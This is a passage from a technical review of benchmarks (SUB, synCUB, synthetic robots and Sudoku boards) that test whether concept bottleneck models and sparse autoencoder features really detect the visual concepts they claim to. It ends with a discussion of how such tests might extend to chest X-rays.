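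The results in the table are percentages. The first column is accuracy on real CUB photographs for the attributes used in SUB. The other columns show how often a model predicted the new attribute and how often it still predicted the replaced one.

| Model and training labels | Accuracy on CUB | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 95.9 | 40.8 | 48.4 |
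| Joint CBM, class-level | 96.1 | 34.3 | 46.0 |
| CEM, class-level | 77.9 | 45.7 | 12.8 |
| Independent CBM, instance-level | 81.6 | 32.8 | 26.4 |
| Joint CBM, instance-level | 83.4 | 27.1 | 32.9 |
| Separate network for each concept | 78.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| People | – | 94.0 | 3.2 |

The independent CBM fell from 95.9% to 40.8%, and the joint CBM from 96.1% to 34.3%. Both predicted the old attribute more often than the new one, as would be expected if they were identifying the species and predicting its usual attributes. Training on instance-level labels did not help the CBMs detect the new attribute. When the labels also reflected the workers' certainty, detection fell to between 6% and 13%, mainly because these models seldom predicted that any attribute was present.

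The drop of more than 50 points is somewhat exaggerated because the two columns measure different things. The first is accuracy, which is inflated by the many absent concepts, and the second is recall, since the new attribute is always present. The separate networks found almost none of the new attributes and still reached 79.4% accuracy on all 112 CUB concepts. It would be fairer to start from the recall of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, which their measured F1 of 0.92 suggests is about 90%. The independent model's drop would then be about 50 points.

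Bader and colleagues found the concept embedding model (CEM) best at detecting new attributes. But their CEM reached only 81.3% on all CUB concepts, compared with 94.9% for the one Saralajew and colleagues audited, so it may not have been trained well enough to represent the method fairly.

### synCUB: a photograph before and after one change

SUB has no "before" picture of each bird, so it cannot show whether a feature responds to a change. Klotz and colleagues built synCUB to test this, using SUB's 33 species and drawing on its 45 attributes. They gave an image editor a CUB photograph and a second photograph that showed the desired attribute. The editor had to change that attribute and preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. This produced 3,063 before-and-after pairs, of which 2,933 remained after checking, covering 43 attributes. They also made synCOCO, a set of everyday scenes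 from which the editor removed one kind of object.

Each synCUB pair adds one attribute and removes another, such as "striped breast" and "solid breast". The test uses the groups of features already matched to the two attributes. Let $I_{add}$ be the group for the added attribute, with z for the features before the edit and $\hat{z}$ for the features after it. The response is

$$\delta_{add} = \max_{i \in I_{add}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{add}} z_i,$$

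which is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The response for the removed attribute, $\delta_{rem}$, works in the same way. The perturbation score, called TAPAScore, is the difference between the two averages over all pairs:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}.$$

If the "striped breast" group switches on and the "solid breast" group switches off, the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. A feature for sparrows might match "striped breast" well on ordinary photographs, but it would not respond when stripes are added to a goldfinch, so it would contribute nothing. On synCOCO, which only removes objects, the maximum is 1.

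Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, as expected. Among trained SAEs on synCUB, those with higher matching scores generally had higher perturbation scores. In SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active per image, however, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On synCOCO with CLIP, the two scores were almost unrelated across SAEs for groups of features and negatively related for single features. The drop in large SAEs was milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and using SAEs of moderate size.

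The divergence may arise partly because a large SAE has more specialised features. A feature that responds to one striped species matches the labels for that species but stays inactive on an edited bird of another species. The "or" rule can also hide a correct response, because if one feature in the group was already active by mistake before the edit, the group cannot switch on when the attribute appears.

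To check for side effects, Klotz and colleagues measured how many groups switched on or off for attributes that the editor was not supposed to change. The share was 21% on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider this low, but on synCUB an edit to one attribute still disturbs about a fifth of the others. Some of these changes are legitimate, since the groups for "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow. The rest could come from unintended edits or from features that respond to more than their concept.

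### Robots and Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues generate images from a known rule instead of using photographs, so every concept label is correct and every concept can vary independently. This makes it easier to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data.

The first task is to sort fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The 7,680 robots differ in nine body parts, and a formula determines how likely each one is to be a Glorp. Pointy feet, for example, raise the probability and knees lower it. The images are too small for the models to detect knees, but during an intervention a person could tell the model whether a robot has them.

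With the seven true concepts, a CBM classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, and 92.0% after the researchers corrected every concept for the robots selected for intervention. An ordinary network reached 88%. The researchers then replaced "pointy or flat feet" with six specific foot shapes, as annotators might do if they had seen only some of the robots. The test set contained four more foot shapes, and the CBM reached only 85.7% after the same corrections. None of the three other architectures was more accurate than the ordinary network either, although they can carry information beyond the named concepts. The CEM's vectors contained the missing foot shape, but its final classifier made little use of it.

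Software can replace human annotators, but the results were worse. When CLIP supplied the concept labels for training, correcting the CBM's concepts to their true values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues then "corrected" each concept to the model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points when they used the true values. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding the extra information in the unrounded scores, known as leakage.

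A small check on real birds, using 25 CUB species and the workers' original labels, gave a similar result. Correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% for a model whose concepts came from CLIP. These figures come from a single training run.

The average accuracy of the corrections can also be misleading. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain possible with perfect answers, but the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

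In the second task, a model checks whether a handwritten Sudoku board is valid. The concepts are 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all of them hold. With sharp images, the CBM detected the rules with 97.5% accuracy, but a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept. With blurry images, accuracy fell to 92.3% and the share of boards with an error rose to 59%. A five-point drop in average concept accuracy can therefore matter a great deal when the target depends on many concepts.

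Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks to diagnose models, not rank them. They expect a finding to carry over to a real task only if that task has the same mechanism, and they warn that accuracy may be higher on their simplified images than on real data.

### Objections to artificial images

A model trained on photographs may fail on SUB because the images are artificial. SUB partly addresses this by including only species whose generated birds were recognised perfectly by a classifier trained on CUB. But a model can recognise a species without detecting its concepts correctly. Bader and colleagues do not report concept accuracy on generated birds with their usual attributes, which would separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the new attribute. However, image artefacts cannot easily explain why the CBMs so often predicted the specific attribute that had been replaced.

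synCUB has a related weakness, because each pair consists of a real photograph and an edited one. Any trace of the editor is present in only one of the two and could switch features on or off. Running the photographs through the editor with an instruction to change nothing would show how often this happens.

Concept scores are supposed to describe the bird in the picture, so a model should not score a blue jay's crown as blue when the image shows a yellow one. Assuming a blue crown is reasonable for classifying the species, since blue jays with yellow crowns do not exist. But real photographs also contain unusual birds, such as the black terns with white underparts. People shown the invented birds named the new attribute correctly in 94% of cases.

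Some of the invented birds do not resemble their species. In the volunteers' check, 27 of the 33 species were recognisable in more than half of their images, and only ten in more than 90%. Bader and colleagues argue that the exact species matters less than having the attribute appear in new combinations. This is fair for a test of whether models can detect the attribute, but the poor resemblance weakens the conclusion that models failed because they recognised the species.

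Selecting images with trained models may bias SUB towards being both harder and easier. Choosing species that a CUB classifier recognises perfectly favours birds with strong species cues, which may lead a CBM to use the lookup shortcut more often than it would for an average species. Choosing attributes and images on which another model was confident favours changes that are easy to see, which should make the test easier. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee every image, but volunteers judged 98.9% of the sampled labels correct. For the same 17 attributes in CUB, the workers' own labels agreed with the species vote in only 57.5% of the photographs where the vote was "present".

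In synCUB, Klotz and colleagues used the CUB-trained classifier only to select pairs for human review. It flagged 54% of the pairs, and they rejected 130 of these. The unflagged pairs entered the dataset without human review, which favours edits that a CUB classifier can recognise. In a later blind check of 300 pairs, reviewers rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. Klotz and colleagues conclude that roughly 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty. Faulty pairs may also remain among the flagged ones, since the original review removed only about 8% of them.

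### Chest X-rays

None of these benchmarks includes chest X-rays, though an equivalent may exist elsewhere. In the closest work described earlier, Maksudov and colleagues used concept vectors to exaggerate or reduce findings in X-rays. Because the vector being tested also produces the edit, the edited images are not independent evidence that the vector represents the finding.

An X-ray version of synCUB could remove a chest tube and leave the pneumothorax, or the reverse. These edits would reveal whether a model had learned to detect pneumothorax from the tube. Checking the edits would be much harder than with birds. Volunteers can see whether a crown is yellow, but judging whether an effusion has disappeared takes a radiologist, and radiologists often disagree about borderline cases. Findings also depend on one another. Removing edema should usually remove a lung opacity as well, so an edit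 that changed only one CheXpert label could produce a medically impossible image.

Pairs of real X-rays might be an alternative to generated edits, because CheXpert has more than three images per patient on average. Two X-rays of the same patient, taken before and after doctors inserted a tube, show a real change. But the patient's position and the pneumothorax may also have changed between the two images, so radiologists would have to select pairs in which little besides the tube differed.
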